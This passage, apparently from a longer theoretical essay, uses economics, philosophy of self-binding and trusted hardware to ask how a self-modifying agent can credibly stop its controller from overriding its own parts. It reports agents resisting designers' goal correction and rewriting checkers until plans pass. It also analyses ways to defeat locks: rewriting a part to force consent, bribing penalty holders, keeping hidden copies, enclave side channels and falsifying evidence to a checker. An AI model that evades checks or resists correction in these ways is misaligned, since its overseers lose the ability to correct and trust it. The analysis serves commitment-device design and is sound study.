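The chess program that sets its own utility to 1 has in effect rewritten the part that judges its play. A controller can do the same to a part that checks its plans for errors. If it changes the checker until a plan passes, the result is no evidence that the plan is sound. A realistic controller wouldn't do this merely to feel successful, but it might do it in the belief that it was repairing the checker. If its goals or beliefs are mistaken, it will judge a checker with different standards to be defective.

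Everitt and colleagues describe several cases of this kind. A learning agent often has to explore by trying actions that look inferior to find out whether they are. Exploring usually lowers the score the agent expects given its current beliefs, so a realistic agent may modify itself to stop exploring. Some designers would like an agent to learn its goals over time. If this learning changes its utility function, a realistic agent will want to modify itself to stop learning. And if the designers gave it the wrong goals, it will resist their attempts to correct those goals.

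In each case, removing the part would make sense by the controller's current standards. But an exploring part, or a checker that disagrees, is most valuable when those standards are wrong, and the controller cannot detect this using the standards themselves. Giving such a part the controller's goals would defeat its purpose, so the agent needs another way to keep the controller from removing it.

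#### Learning the work

The rewritten part in the numerical example had information about how its search would affect the joint surplus. A part that learns by trial and error has to discover this, and the joint result may be a poor training signal. If an agent with many parts fails, every part receives the same bad score, including those that performed well.

In *Feudal Reinforcement Learning*, Dayan and Hinton (1993) deliberately gave the parts of their system different goals. They arranged the system like a feudal estate, in which managers set tasks for sub-managers, who set tasks for those below them. Each manager has absolute power to reward or punish its sub-managers. Under a principle called reward hiding, a manager must reward a sub-manager for completing the task it set, even if the result doesn't satisfy the task set by the manager's own superior. A sub-manager that fails at its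 task earns nothing, even if it happens to accomplish the superior's task.

The rule protects the sub-manager's learning from the manager's mistakes, though it seems perverse if only the final result matters. Managers set many foolish tasks early on, when a sub-manager rewarded only for the whole system's success would learn very little. Under reward hiding, a sub-manager can become good at its own work before the system has reached its overall goal.

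Dayan and Hinton tested the system on a maze of 32 by 32 squares. They divided the maze into quarters, and each quarter into quarters again, with a manager for each region. A manager could order a move north, south, east or west, or a search within the current region. The feudal system was slower at first than a standard learning program with no hierarchy, because it wasted many moves on orders that made no sense, but it then learned to find the goal much faster. It also learned faster after they moved the goal, since the lower levels had already learned to get around. Dayan and Hinton advised caution about the comparison because they had made little effort to tune either program.

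More recent work points the same way. *Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchies for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Ahilan and Dayan, 2019) applied the idea to groups of agents in which a manager sets subgoals and workers earn rewards for reaching them. When the manager had an adequate set of subgoals to choose from, these groups performed substantially better than groups whose members all shared one reward, and the advantage was clearest in larger groups.

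Obedience has drawbacks too. A sub-manager has to learn every task its manager might set, whether or not the task is useful, and it can't bypass a manager whose order is obviously wrong. Dayan and Hinton accepted these drawbacks to get faster learning. Their trained system still made some poor moves near the edges of its regions.

Reward hiding is a kind of promise that firms find hard to keep. The council that cancelled the computer centre's bonus broke a similar one. The managers in the maze always followed the reward-hiding rule because Dayan and Hinton had written it into the program and no manager could change it, but a self-modifying agent would be able to change such a rule.

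## Can an agent lock itself out if it can also remove the lock?

The managers in Dayan and Hinton's maze could not change the rule that bound them. A controller that wrote such a rule for itself would be more like a ruler who makes his country's laws. Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that no law binds such a ruler, because he can repeal any law he dislikes and is therefore free even before he repeals it. Since "he that can bind, can release", Hobbes thought the same was true of anyone bound only to himself.

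Hobbes's argument depends only on the sovereign's power to repeal laws, and he applied it to assemblies as well as to single rulers. A self-modifying agent has the same power over its own code. Suppose the controller adds a line to its program requiring it to accept every project the part finds. In the original numerical example, this line would raise the joint surplus from 0.1875 to 0.375 if the part could rely on it. But when a bad project arrives, the controller can avoid a loss of 0.5 by deleting the line before it runs.

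### Promises to oneself

Philosophers now discuss Hobbes's argument mainly as a puzzle about duties to oneself. Marcus Singer gave the modern version in 1959. If A has a duty to B, then B has a right against A. B can give up this right and release A from the duty. But nobody can release himself from a duty. If all three statements are true, nobody can have a duty to himself, and a promise to oneself is only a firm intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself* compares an obligation that one can escape at will to "a prison with an open gate".

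One reply is that being able to get free is different from being free already. G. A. Cohen argued against Hobbes that a law binds the lawmaker until he repeals it, and Connie Rosati made the same point about promises to oneself. Daniel Muñoz, in *The Paradox of Duties to Oneself* (2020), extends the point to duties to oneself in general. He borrows from other philosophers the comparison to ropes that bind a man even though they would fall off at his slightest movement, and to a door that is locked even though it would unlock itself for anyone who tried to go through.

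This may rescue the idea of a duty to oneself, but it doesn't help the controller. The part can rely on the door only if it will keep the controller out, and it won't if it unlocks for everyone. Muñoz accepts a similar point. He argues that if a sovereign can change the law at will, a law against littering gives the sovereign no reason not to litter, only a reason not to litter before changing the law.

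Janis Schaab, in *Binding Oneself*, thinks this concedes too much. He describes a painter who destroys his masterpiece because his brother has ridiculed it, and then blames himself. The blame would make no sense if the painter had cancelled his duty by destroying the painting. Paul Schofield had compared a person with such duties to a detainee who holds the keys to her own handcuffs. Schaab replies that releasing oneself is harder than it looks, because the release has to come from the right point of view. A man who owes it to himself as a philosopher to finish a paper cannot cancel that duty just because he feels like playing video games. Yuliya Kanygina, whom Schaab discusses, requires a release to reflect a person's considered commitments. A medical student who injects himself with an experimental drug out of bravado fails this test, while a leading scientist who has weighed the risks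 passes it.

These obstacles exist because people can't simply choose what they would endorse on reflection. A self-modifying agent may be able to, because if only its philosopher subsystem can grant the release, the agent can rewrite that subsystem so that it does.

### Letting someone else hold the release

A promise to another person is harder to escape, because that person decides whether to release the promisor. The promisee can also give this power to a third party. Rousseau similarly argued that citizens can have duties to a sovereign people that includes them, because each citizen is only part of it. He thought the sovereign as a whole could not owe itself anything, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Obligations to Oneself*. By the same reasoning, a controller could be bound to the rest of the agent if the rest held the power to release it.

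Requiring the part's consent before the controller may reject a project would work very well in the numerical example. When the controller rejects a bad project, it saves 0.5 but the part loses 1. The part won't consent for less than 1, and the controller won't offer more than 0.5, so the promise holds. The part can therefore search as hard as it would if the controller couldn't reject anything.

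But the controller can also rewrite the part. When a bad project arrives, it can change the part so that it always consents, and then ask. It has then followed the agreed procedure and given up nothing to be released. In Muñoz's human example, you have promised a friend a lift from the airport, but you know she will gladly release you if you ask. He argues that the promise then gives you no reason to drive there, only a reason not to stay at home without calling her. The controller can make a rewritten part just as willing to release it. If the original part has adapted to the prospect of being rewritten, it searches at 0.25, as it did when there was no promise.

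This rewrite differs in timing from the helpful one in the previous section, where the controller made the part work harder by changing its motives before the search. Here, the controller waits until the work is over and changes the part only to obtain its consent.

Consent obtained this way may well be invalid, like the consent of a patient whom the surgeon has drugged. That would make the override wrong, but no harder to carry out. A promise can also create a real obligation without being credible for other reasons. Molina (2023), in *Promises, Commitments, and the Nature of Obligation*, argues that a person can have a real obligation to someone else and still keep the power to release herself. The part could rely on the controller's promise only if something stopped the controller from rewriting the part.

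### How people bind themselves

Economists came to self-binding through the study of saving. Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked whether a person who makes the best possible plan for spending his money will later follow it if nothing unexpected happens. He found that people generally won't if they value a pleasure less the further away it is.

Suppose that in 1956 a man gives pleasures in 1957 a weight of 0.5 and pleasures in 1958 a weight of 0.4. He plans as if 1958 matters 80% as much as 1957. When 1957 arrives, it has a weight of 1 and 1958 has a weight of 0.5, so 1958 now matters only half as much, and he spends some of the money he had meant to keep. Strotz proved that a person will always follow his earlier plan only if the weight falls by the same proportion for each unit of time, as in *kᵗ*. The agents that Everitt and colleagues studied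 discount in this way, so they avoid this conflict. The controller can still have a different conflict, because the part reacts to what it expects the controller to do.

According to Strotz, a person who foresees the conflict has two options. He can precommit, either irrevocably or by arranging a penalty for his future self, or he can allow for his future disobedience when he makes the plan. A boss takes the second option if she expects to reject every project that costs her money and plans accordingly.

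Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, studied self-binding as a way to influence other people. For example, an army that burns the bridges behind it shows its enemy that it cannot retreat. Schelling (1980), in *The intimate contest for self-command*, turned to people who bind themselves against their own later wishes. They put the alarm clock across the room, or ask a friend to ration their cigarettes. In one corporate dining room, people had to order lunch by telephone at 9:30 a.m., before they were hungry.

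Elster (2003), in *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it*, calls these two uses strategic and nonstrategic precommitment. A controller that binds itself for the sake of one of its parts does a little of both, since it restrains itself in order to change how another part of the same agent behaves.

Elster's best-known example is Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) points out that he also put wax in the rowers' ears. The wax protected the rowers from the song, but it also kept them from hearing any order to untie him, which they might have obeyed if he had relied on the ropes alone.

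Good experimental evidence shows that such devices can change what people do. Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin (2006) worked with a bank in the Philippines to offer a savings account to 710 randomly chosen current and former customers, of whom 202, or 28%, opened one. The account blocked withdrawals until a date or savings target that the customer had chosen. After a year, average savings had grown by 81 percentage points more among everyone offered the account, including those who declined, than in the control group. However, the trial tested whether a lock restrains the person who accepts it. A part of a self-modifying agent also needs to be able to trust that the lock will stay in place, and the trial did not test this because customers had no way to change the bank's rules.

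### What makes a lock hard to undo

Commitment devices differ in what stands in the way of someone who wants to undo them.

| What makes undoing hard | Human example | How a self-modifying agent might undo it |
|---|---|---|
| A capability no longer exists | Burning a bridge | Rebuild it or restore it from a copy |
| An outsider holds the key | A savings account that blocks withdrawals | Persuade, pay or deceive the outsider |
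| Undoing brings a penalty | A bet that one will keep one's word | Pay the penalty or buy a release |
| The necessary information is missing | Burning letters unread | Look again or keep a hidden copy |

How firmly an agent binds itself by destroying a capability depends on how easily it can get the capability back. Schelling describes a smoker who grinds up his cigarettes in disgust and three hours later is looking for a shop that is still open. A self-modifying agent may find it even easier to reverse its decision. If it deletes the code that lets it reject projects, it can write that code again. The LessWrong page *Pre-commitment* lists rewriting one's source code as a formal precommitment, alongside handing over a deposit and making a public statement. But if the agent can rewrite its code a second time, the first rewrite binds it more like a public statement than a deposit.

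A penalty can fail to bind someone if the person who would collect it can be paid to waive it. Schelling illustrated this with the sale of a house that is worth $20,000 to the buyer, as the seller knows. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Any higher price would now cost him more than the house is worth to him, so $16,000 seems to be the most the seller can get. But the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet. The third party has good reason to agree, since he would otherwise receive nothing.

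A controller could cancel its own penalty in the same way. Suppose it must pay an outsider 0.6 every time it rejects a project. When a bad project arrives, rejecting it would save 0.5 and cost 0.6, so without a deal the controller would accept it and the outsider would get nothing. If the controller offers the outsider 0.1 to waive the penalty, the outsider gains 0.1 and the controller ends up 0.4 better off than if it had accepted the project. The part loses 1, so it would pay the outsider to refuse if it had something to pay with. Schelling suggested making bets with many people, so that negotiating with all of them would be too expensive. If the penalty destroys something valuable instead of transferring it, there is also nobody to pay for a waiver.

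Ignorance works differently because it removes the reason to break the promise. Seneca tells how Julius Caesar, after winning a civil war, burned letters that other Romans had sent to his enemy Pompey. Caesar did not trust himself to stay calm if he learned who had written them, and burning them meant he did not have to rely on self-control.

### Deleting an option

Scott Garrabrant's *Subagents of Cartesian Frames* can be used to describe exactly what a lock has to remove. A Cartesian frame is a table with a row for each choice the agent could make and a column for each way its environment could be. Each cell contains the outcome of that choice in that environment. When an agent precommits not to do something, it deletes a row and becomes a weaker agent, which Garrabrant calls a subagent of the original. His formal definition of a subagent also covers a football player's relation to his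 team.

Garrabrant treats two tables as equivalent if they differ only in duplicate rows or columns. This equivalence matters for a controller that can rebuild an option it has deleted.

| Controller's choice | If a good project arrives | If a bad project arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | Accepted | Accepted |
| Reject bad projects | Accepted | Rejected |
| Rebuild the ability to reject, then reject bad projects | Accepted | Rejected |

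The bottom two rows have the same outcomes, so deleting one of them leaves an equivalent table. If the controller can rebuild the deleted option instantly and without effort, deleting it has no real effect. To lock itself, the controller has to delete every row in which it rejects a bad project, including any that depend on methods it hasn't thought of yet.

If rebuilding the option lowers the controller's payoff, the bottom row leads to a different outcome, in which the controller rejects the project but ends up with less, so deleting the middle row makes a difference. In the numerical example, the controller gains 0.5 by rejecting a bad project, so it won't rebuild the option if doing so would lower its payoff by more than 0.5. A removable lock can therefore be as good as an unbreakable one, at least when the controller never gains more by overriding than it loses by removing the lock.

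Even permanently removing a row may not restrain the agent. In Garrabrant's example, Alice can choose cake, choose pie or let Bob decide. If she commits never to let Bob decide, she has a free choice between cake and pie, whatever Bob prefers. Her table is then the same as the one for Alice and Bob acting as a single agent, so giving up an option has left her as powerful as the two of them together. Garrabrant also found that when the number of options is infinite, there are pairs of different tables that turn into each other if the agent keeps deleting the top row. An agent with infinitely many ways to override a part could therefore give them up one by one without ever becoming more restrained.

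The frames define a lock but don't measure its benefit. A lock helps because the subsystem searches harder once it can see that the controller has lost the option to override it. Projects then arrive more often, but a frame can't show this because it is a table of possible outcomes without probabilities.

### Locks on locks

If the controller can delete the rule against rejecting projects, adding a second rule against deleting the first doesn't help, because the controller can delete the second rule too. A third rule to protect the second would have the same weakness. A single rule against changing any rule, including itself, doesn't solve the problem either. A rule in a program has an effect only because other code reads it and acts on it, and the controller can change that code instead.

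Hobbes described a similar regress in politics. Some lawyers held that only Parliament could control the common law, and he replied that this was true only if nobody else could dissolve Parliament. Anyone with the right to dissolve it could control its members and therefore "controule their controulings". The chain ends with the sovereign, whom nobody else can dissolve. Inside a self-modifying agent, the chain of locks likewise leads back to the controller, unless something beyond the controller's power interrupts it.

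A person or institution that the controller cannot rewrite might do this. A layer of the agent's architecture that its own operations cannot change might also do it, or a physical fact might, such as the destruction of the only copy of a password.

The regress can also end if removing the locks would lose the controller more than it would gain. If rejecting a bad project would raise its payoff by 0.5, but it must first remove ten locks and each removal lowers its payoff by 0.06, the total loss of 0.6 is enough to deter it. One such lock would not be enough. This works only if the controller has to remove the locks one at a time. If it can replace the whole program in one step, the number of locks makes no difference.

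A delay can protect a part even if the lock is otherwise easy to remove, because the lock needs to last only as long as the temptation. The diners who ordered at 9:30 could choose a different lunch the next day. If the controller has to decide on a project within an hour but needs a day to restore its ability to reject, it can't override the part on that project. This protection fails if the controller can foresee the temptation and start restoring that ability a day early.

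The part also has to know that the lock is real. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, an essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk, considers whether advanced AI systems could make believable commitments to one another. Simple automatic devices are attractive because others can see how they work. But the essay warns that the intelligent agent that set up such a device is still there, and may have arranged its surroundings so that it can break its word. An agent could also secretly change something else before rewriting itself to be easy to inspect. A part could examine every line of the controller's current code and still miss a backup stored on another machine.

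### Trusted hardware

Modern computer chips offer a partial solution. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected area of a chip that the computer's own operating system cannot read or alter. Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, explain how artificial agents could use enclaves to make their commitments credible.

Remote attestation lets an outsider check which program is running in the enclave. The chip loads the program and computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program. It then signs the fingerprint with a secret key that only a genuine chip has. The outsider verifies the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of a program they have already examined. If the fingerprints match, the outsider can send encrypted data to the enclave, which decrypts it, processes it and replies without revealing the data to the computer's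 owner.

A one-time program goes further by running exactly once and then deleting the secrets it would need to run again, so nobody can keep trying different inputs until it gives the result they want. Schlegel and Sun note that quantum mechanics could make such programs possible in theory, but that practical versions rely on trusted execution environments.

A controller could put the rule "accept every project" into an enclave, together with the only key that can sign an acceptance. Before searching, the part would use remote attestation to check that the rule was there. The controller could no longer edit the rule, but it could still switch off the machine or ignore the signed acceptance. To prevent this, something outside the controller's power has to act on the signature. For example, a bank might release the money for a project as soon as it receives a valid acceptance, under an agreement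 that the controller cannot cancel.

Schlegel and Sun cite tests on Nvidia's Hopper chips in which the hardware protection slowed language models by less than 7%. But researchers have extracted secrets from enclaves through side channels, which are indirect signs of what a program is doing, such as how long it takes to fetch data or which parts of the memory it uses. A technique called oblivious RAM can disguise the pattern of memory use, and careful programming can close some of the other side channels. A controller that runs on the same machine would have unusually good opportunities to look for the rest. Cryptographic locks can also weaken over time as researchers find better attacks and computers become more powerful.

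### Committing to forget

Game theory usually assumes perfect recall, so players never forget what they knew or did. Schlegel and Sun ask what would change if a player could take an imaginary pill, X, that erased chosen memories. In their model, the pill works once and has no direct effect on anyone's payoff. The player cannot recover what he has forgotten, but he remembers taking the pill. The other players see him take it and can adjust their behaviour, which makes forgetting useful as a commitment.

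One use of X is to solve a problem that the economist Kenneth Arrow identified in the sale of information. A buyer wants to examine the information before he pays for it, but once he has seen it, he no longer needs to buy it. With X, he can commit to forgetting the information if he decides not to buy it, so the seller can safely show it to him.

A controller could use the same idea to stop itself from overriding a part. Suppose the boss in the original numerical example had to decide whether to accept a project before she could find out what it was worth to her. The average project is worth 0.25 to her, so she would accept every one. The subordinate could count on this, so he would search as hard as under a binding promise, even though she could still say no. Crémer's arm's-length principal also benefited from knowing less, though in that case ignorance made a threat credible.

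The boss would still like to examine a project before deciding, because there is a 50% chance that doing so would save her 0.5. A look is therefore worth 0.25 to her, so the barrier must cost more than 0.25 to get past. A lock on her power to reject bad projects would have to cost more than 0.5 to remove. The barrier can be weaker because she has to decide whether to break it before she knows whether the project is bad.

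This method fails if the average project isn't worth accepting. In the variant where a bad project is worth −1.2 to the controller, an unknown project is worth −0.1 on average to a self-interested controller, so it would reject everything and the part would stop searching. A controller that cares about the joint surplus would still accept unknown projects, because they add 0.9 to that surplus on average.

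People can't prove that they have forgotten something, and Schlegel and Sun point out that a computer program could keep a hidden copy. They suggest using trusted hardware to rule this out. It would be simpler if the controller never received the information. The part could encrypt each project, and an enclave could hold the key and release it only after the controller had accepted. But a controller that can read the part's memory would not need the key, so the part would also have to run its search inside an enclave.

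## Can a lock stop harmful overrides and still allow useful ones?

A lock that prevents every override also prevents the useful ones. Suppose a firm buys its supplier and binds itself never to interfere. The supplier's manager can then work as hard as he did before the sale, but the firm could have had the same result without the purchase. A total lock therefore doesn't solve Williamson's puzzle, because it gives up the useful interventions that were the reason for the merger. Similarly, an agent that could never overrule its parts would have little use for a controller.

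### A rare disaster

The original example of the boss and her subordinate doesn't show this drawback, because none of her overrides produces a net gain. Adding a rare disaster reveals it. (This extension is not in the paper by Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, and its numbers are again only illustrative.) The subordinate still gains 1 from an accepted project. The boss gains 1 with probability 0.5, loses 0.5 with probability 0.49, and loses 10 with probability 0.01. The subordinate can't influence which kind of project he finds.

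Without a lock, she still rejects half of his finds, so his search stays at 0.25 and the joint surplus at 0.1875.

With a total lock, he searches at 0.5. The average find adds 0.5 × 2 + 0.49 × 0.5 − 0.01 × 9 = 1.155 to their joint payoff, so the surplus is 0.5 × 1.155 − 0.25 = 0.3275. This is much better than no lock, but she now has to accept disasters that each destroy 9 units of joint value. If she lost 100 in a disaster instead of 10, the surplus under a total lock would be about −0.12, and they would be better off if he never searched.

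Ideally, the controller would reject only the disasters. He would then expect 99% of his finds to survive and search at 0.495. The average find would add 1.245, and the surplus would be 0.495 × 1.245 − 0.245 ≈ 0.371, however large the losses from disasters would have been. But she can avoid a loss of 0.5 by calling an ordinary losing find a disaster. A selective lock therefore needs either a condition that something other than the controller can check, or a penalty that makes her unwilling to override just to avoid a loss of 0.5.

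### Conditions that someone else can check

*Flexibility versus security in agency contracts with moral hazard* (Bozzoli and Pommey, 2025) studies a similar situation. A project owner hires a worker, and after the worker has put in his effort, the owner learns how much she could earn by abandoning the project. She can decide in advance what cancellation rights she will have.

If outsiders can verify what the owner would earn elsewhere, the contract can state exactly when she may cancel. This produces the best possible result without a cancellation fee. If only she knows the figure, a clause that depends on her report adds nothing, because she will report whatever suits her at that point. Bozzoli and Pommey describe this as an adverse selection (hidden information) problem between the owner and her future self.

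Verification alone is not enough, however. The owner has promised the worker a bonus if the project succeeds, so the project is worth less to her than to the two of them together. She would sometimes want to cancel even when everyone can see that she should continue, and the contract has to prevent that. Likewise, a checker that only reported that no disaster was coming would not restrain a controller that could ignore the report.

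Checking can also be expensive. Halac and Yared (2016), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification*, consider a principal who sets limits for someone who is better informed than she is but wants to spend too much. She can pay for an audit that reveals what he knows. If audits are cheap enough, the best rule is a threshold with an escape clause. He can spend any amount up to the threshold without giving a reason. If the threshold is too tight for his circumstances, he can request an audit and receive the efficient amount. Auditing every case is never best, no matter how cheap audits are.

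Many real rules have this form. Division managers work within a budget but can apply to headquarters for more. Since 2010, Germany's fiscal rule has allowed the government to exceed its limits in natural disasters and other emergencies outside its control. Parliament has to approve the exception and a plan for reducing the accumulated excess. In international trade, governments may choose any tariff below a negotiated cap, but they have to verify their circumstances to exceed it (Beshkar and Bond, 2017, *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements*).

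In a self-modifying agent, the controller is like the division manager, since it has the information and tends to intervene too much. The agent's designers, or the controller at an earlier time, would set the rule. Halac and Yared have an encouraging result for such an agent, which is that the simplest rule also suits a principal with a limited ability to keep promises. When audits are more expensive, a principal can sometimes do better by auditing only middling requests, but she then has to stick to decisions that look wasteful after the audit. If she can't commit to that, the simplest rule, a threshold with an escape clause, is best whenever auditing is worthwhile at all.

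In the disaster example, an audit that costs 0.1 would work almost perfectly. The boss would request it only for disasters, because an ordinary loser would fail it, and the surplus would stay at about 0.371.

The lock can tolerate a checker that makes mistakes if requesting an audit carries a fee. Suppose the checker wrongly certifies 10% of ordinary losers as disasters. Requesting an audit for an ordinary loser would then save her 0.05 on average, so any fee above 0.05 would deter her. If the checker certified everything, the fee would have to be more than 0.5, and it would be the only thing restraining her.

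### A price on overriding

Suppose there is no checker, but overriding carries a fee, so that every rejection burns 1 unit of something the boss values. She would now accept an ordinary loser, because rejecting it would burn 1 to save 0.5, but she would still reject a disaster, because that burns 1 to save 10. The subordinate searches at 0.495. The average find adds 1.245 minus the 0.01 that the boss expects to burn, so the surplus is 0.495 × 1.235 − 0.245 ≈ 0.366.

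Any override penalty between 0.5 and 10 stops harmful overrides and still allows useful ones, so whoever sets it needs only a rough idea of the stakes. A higher penalty wastes more each time a disaster occurs, though, and above about 8.8 the waste outweighs the benefit and a total lock would be better.

Nothing is wasted if the boss pays the price to the subordinate. At a price of 1, he receives 1 from every find, whether she accepts it or not, and he searches at 0.5. She still rejects only disasters, and the surplus rises to 0.5 × 1.245 − 0.25 = 0.3725. She overrides exactly when her loss from the project would be greater than his gain, which is the selective intervention that Williamson thought headquarters could not promise. If she paid more than 1, the subordinate would prefer disasters to good projects, which would be dangerous if he could influence what he found. Inside an agent, the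 boss would have to transfer something scarce, such as processing time, and not just a larger reward signal.

| | Search | Joint surplus |
|---|---|---|
| No lock | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| Total lock | 0.5 | 0.3275 |
| Each override burns 1 | 0.495 | 0.366 |
| Free, accurate check for disasters | 0.495 | 0.371 |
| Each override pays the subordinate 1 | 0.5 | 0.3725 |

#### Overruling a central banker

The political scientist Susanne Lohmann analysed a drawback of this kind in 1992, in a model of monetary policy. Governments are tempted to create surprise inflation to raise employment. Businesses and workers expect this and raise prices and wages in advance, so the country gets the inflation without the extra jobs. A government can reduce the problem by appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does. But such a banker will do too little in a severe recession.

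In Lohmann's model, the government can overrule the central banker but incurs a penalty for doing so. Without a penalty, his appointment would not restrain the government, but if the government could never overrule him, he could ignore even an extreme crisis. The government does best with a penalty between these extremes.

Lohmann (2003), in *Why Do Institutions Matter?*, explains why the government never has to incur the loss from overruling the banker. In extreme circumstances, the banker gives way just far enough to avoid being overruled. As an invented example, suppose the government's loss is the square of the gap between the interest-rate cut it wants and the cut it gets. The banker always prefers to cut half as much as the government wants, and overruling him would leave the government with a loss of 4. In a mild recession, the government wants a cut of 2 points and the banker chooses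 1. The government's loss is only 1, so it leaves him alone. In a severe recession, the government wants a cut of 6 points and the banker would prefer 3. That would give the government a loss of 9, so it would overrule him. He therefore cuts by 4, which reduces the government's loss to 4 and leaves it no reason to overrule him.

A part of an agent could give way similarly if it knew what its projects would do to the controller. When the boss burns 1 to reject a disaster, the subordinate gets nothing from the project anyway. If he withdrew it himself, she would save the 1 and could offer him a share of it.

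### Limits that need no reasons

A selective lock can also limit how far the controller may go, whatever its reasons. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) shows when this approach is best, using the example of a person who wants to save but expects to be tempted to spend.

The person divides a sum *y* between spending now, *c*, and saving, *k*. He learns his need for money, θ, which nobody else can verify, and then chooses *c* and *k* to maximize θU(*c*) + βW(*k*), where U and W measure the value of spending and saving. β is at most 1, and a lower β means a stronger temptation to spend. Before learning θ, he would like his later self to maximize θU(*c*) + W(*k*), with full weight on saving. He can restrict his later choices in any way, but he can't make the restrictions depend on θ.

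Amador and colleagues proved that the best restriction always includes a minimum level of savings that binds whenever the need, θ, is above some level. A later self with a very high θ wants to spend more than the earlier self would accept at any level of need, so there is no point in giving him discretion at the top of the range.

For example, suppose the person has $90, both values are logarithmic, β is 0.8, and θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5. The best rule requires him to save at least $40, so he can spend at most $50. This limit restricts him only when θ is above 1, and it is correct on average for those cases. When θ is 1.5, he would spend about $59 without the rule, and his earlier self would have wanted him to spend $54, but the rule holds him to $50. He gives up some spending when his need is greatest because he can't prove that the need is genuine.

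Under one further condition, the minimum is the whole of the best rule, and the person can choose freely above it. Let F(θ) be the probability that the need is θ or less, and let f(θ) be its density. The condition is that

G(θ) = F(θ) + (1 − β)θf(θ)

never falls as θ rises, up to the point where the minimum binds. In other words, the density must not drop too steeply. With β = 0.8, it may fall by at most 6% for each 1% increase in θ. Amador and colleagues proved that a simple minimum is best if and only if this condition holds. It holds for many common distributions, and for almost any distribution when the temptation is weak. When it fails, the person can do better with a more complicated rule, such as one that forbids a middle range of spending levels.

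A similar limit on a controller would let it make small adjustments to a part but not large ones. This needs no checker, but it works only if interventions can vary in size. The boss can only accept or reject, so a limit on a single decision would either leave her free to choose or remove her choice entirely.

She could, however, have a limited number of rejections, as long as something she can't reset keeps the count. If she may reject one project in every hundred, she will try to save that rejection for a disaster. This is imperfect, because about 37% of runs of a hundred contain no disaster, and she will probably use the rejection on an ordinary losing project near the end. Another 26% contain at least two disasters, and she can stop only one. The errors even out over longer runs.

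The designer also has to know roughly how often each case will occur to set a good limit. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) suggests randomizing the rule can help when the designer doesn't know this. The best random rule in its model always permits one default action and sometimes also permits a range of higher actions whose limits are drawn at random.

### Partial commitment

Economists use "partial commitment" for all arrangements between complete freedom and a total lock. Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier (2022), in *The Limits of Commitment*, divide the models into two groups. In some, people choose an action but can revise it later, at fixed times, at random or by paying a cost. In others, they rule out certain actions and can choose freely among the rest. For example, a fishing company that sends out only ten boats commits to a maximum catch but not to an exact one.

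Even an unreliable lock can be worth having. *An Investigation of the Gains from Commitment in Monetary Policy* (Schaumburg and Tambalotti, 2003) models a central bank that breaks its promises with a constant, publicly known probability. Suppose the total lock in the disaster example failed half the time, after a project had arrived. The subordinate would expect 75% of his finds to survive and would search at 0.375. The surplus would be about 0.263, so the lock would keep slightly more than half the gain from a perfect one.

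A badly designed lock can be worse than none. *The Limits of Limited Commitment* (Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier, 2024) gives an example in which two firms choose how much to produce. Without commitment, each produces about 0.45. Suppose instead that one firm, the leader, must first commit either to a medium amount, between 1/8 and 1/3, or to staying outside that range. If it commits to staying outside, its rival may expect it to produce very little and so produce a lot, which would make producing very little the leader's best response. To avoid this, the leader may settle for 1/3 and earn about a third less than it would have without having to commit.

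This cannot happen if the leader's options are unbroken ranges that don't overlap, or if the leader can decline to commit. A rule that let a controller make small repairs and complete rewrites, but nothing in between, would have the dangerous kind of gap.

### How a self-modifying agent could defeat the lock

#### Lowering the price

If the controller can lower the price below 0.5, it will reject ordinary losers again, and the surplus will fall back to 0.1875 once the part adapts. A second rule protecting the price would have the same regress problem as any other lock on a lock.

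In Lohmann's account, an audience imposes the penalty on governments. A government can legally dismiss its central banker, but voters may then turn against it, unions may demand higher wages, and investors may take their money elsewhere. The government can't abolish these reactions by decree. The penalty on an agent would similarly have to come from a source outside the controller's power.

The design also has to account for the easiest way to avoid the penalty. Suppose the controller can disable the whole mechanism for a one-time penalty of 3. Each ordinary loser it then rejects saves it 0.5, so the one-time penalty would deter it if it expected one loser but not if it expected ten.

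The controller also shouldn't set its own price for overrides. In the disaster example, a self-interested boss earns 0.125 without a lock but only about 0.121 when each override destroys 1 unit of payoff, so she wouldn't adopt the price unless she received some of the subordinate's gain. Bozzoli and Pommey find a similar problem when owners choose their own cancellation fees. Unless the project is very weak, the owner leaves herself too free to cancel, which a legal minimum fee could correct. In the 2026 version of their paper, they conclude that the contracts owners choose are always socially inefficient.

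#### Misreporting the condition

A controller that can't change the condition for opening the lock may still be able to change the evidence. It could alter a harmless project's records to make the project look like a disaster, and even a checker that works correctly would then open the lock. The checker therefore needs its own access to the facts, such as a sealed copy of what the subsystem produced, and the controller must not be able to rewrite the checker.

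If no such evidence exists, the design should not depend on reports. A price works without reports because the controller's willingness to pay reveals how much is at stake. A fixed limit also works without them, although it will sometimes stop a justified intervention.

#### Meeting an unforeseen case

No list of conditions for opening a lock will be complete. Halac and Yared make this point about fiscal constitutions, which can't prescribe a policy for every possible shock. A lock that opens only for listed disasters will stay shut during one that nobody thought of.

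A price works better for new kinds of disaster, because the controller's decision to pay it depends on how much she stands to lose, not on the cause. If a boss would lose 50 from an unforeseen project, she will pay 1 to stop it. However, a price can fail when the scale of the stakes changes. If all projects became four times as large, she would lose 2 from an ordinary losing project, and a price of 1 would no longer deter her from stopping it. The design therefore needs a way to adjust the price without giving the controller control over the adjustment.

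Lohmann describes how monetary institutions can deal with surprises by making their commitments to an audience that can recognize a good excuse. Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, began announcing yearly targets for the money supply in 1973 and regularly missed them. It explained each miss to a small group of experts, who understood the reasons, and its reputation did not suffer. Millions of voters could not have judged the explanations as well. An agent could similarly answer to an outside judge with some discretion, but the controller would then have a reason to try to persuade the judge.

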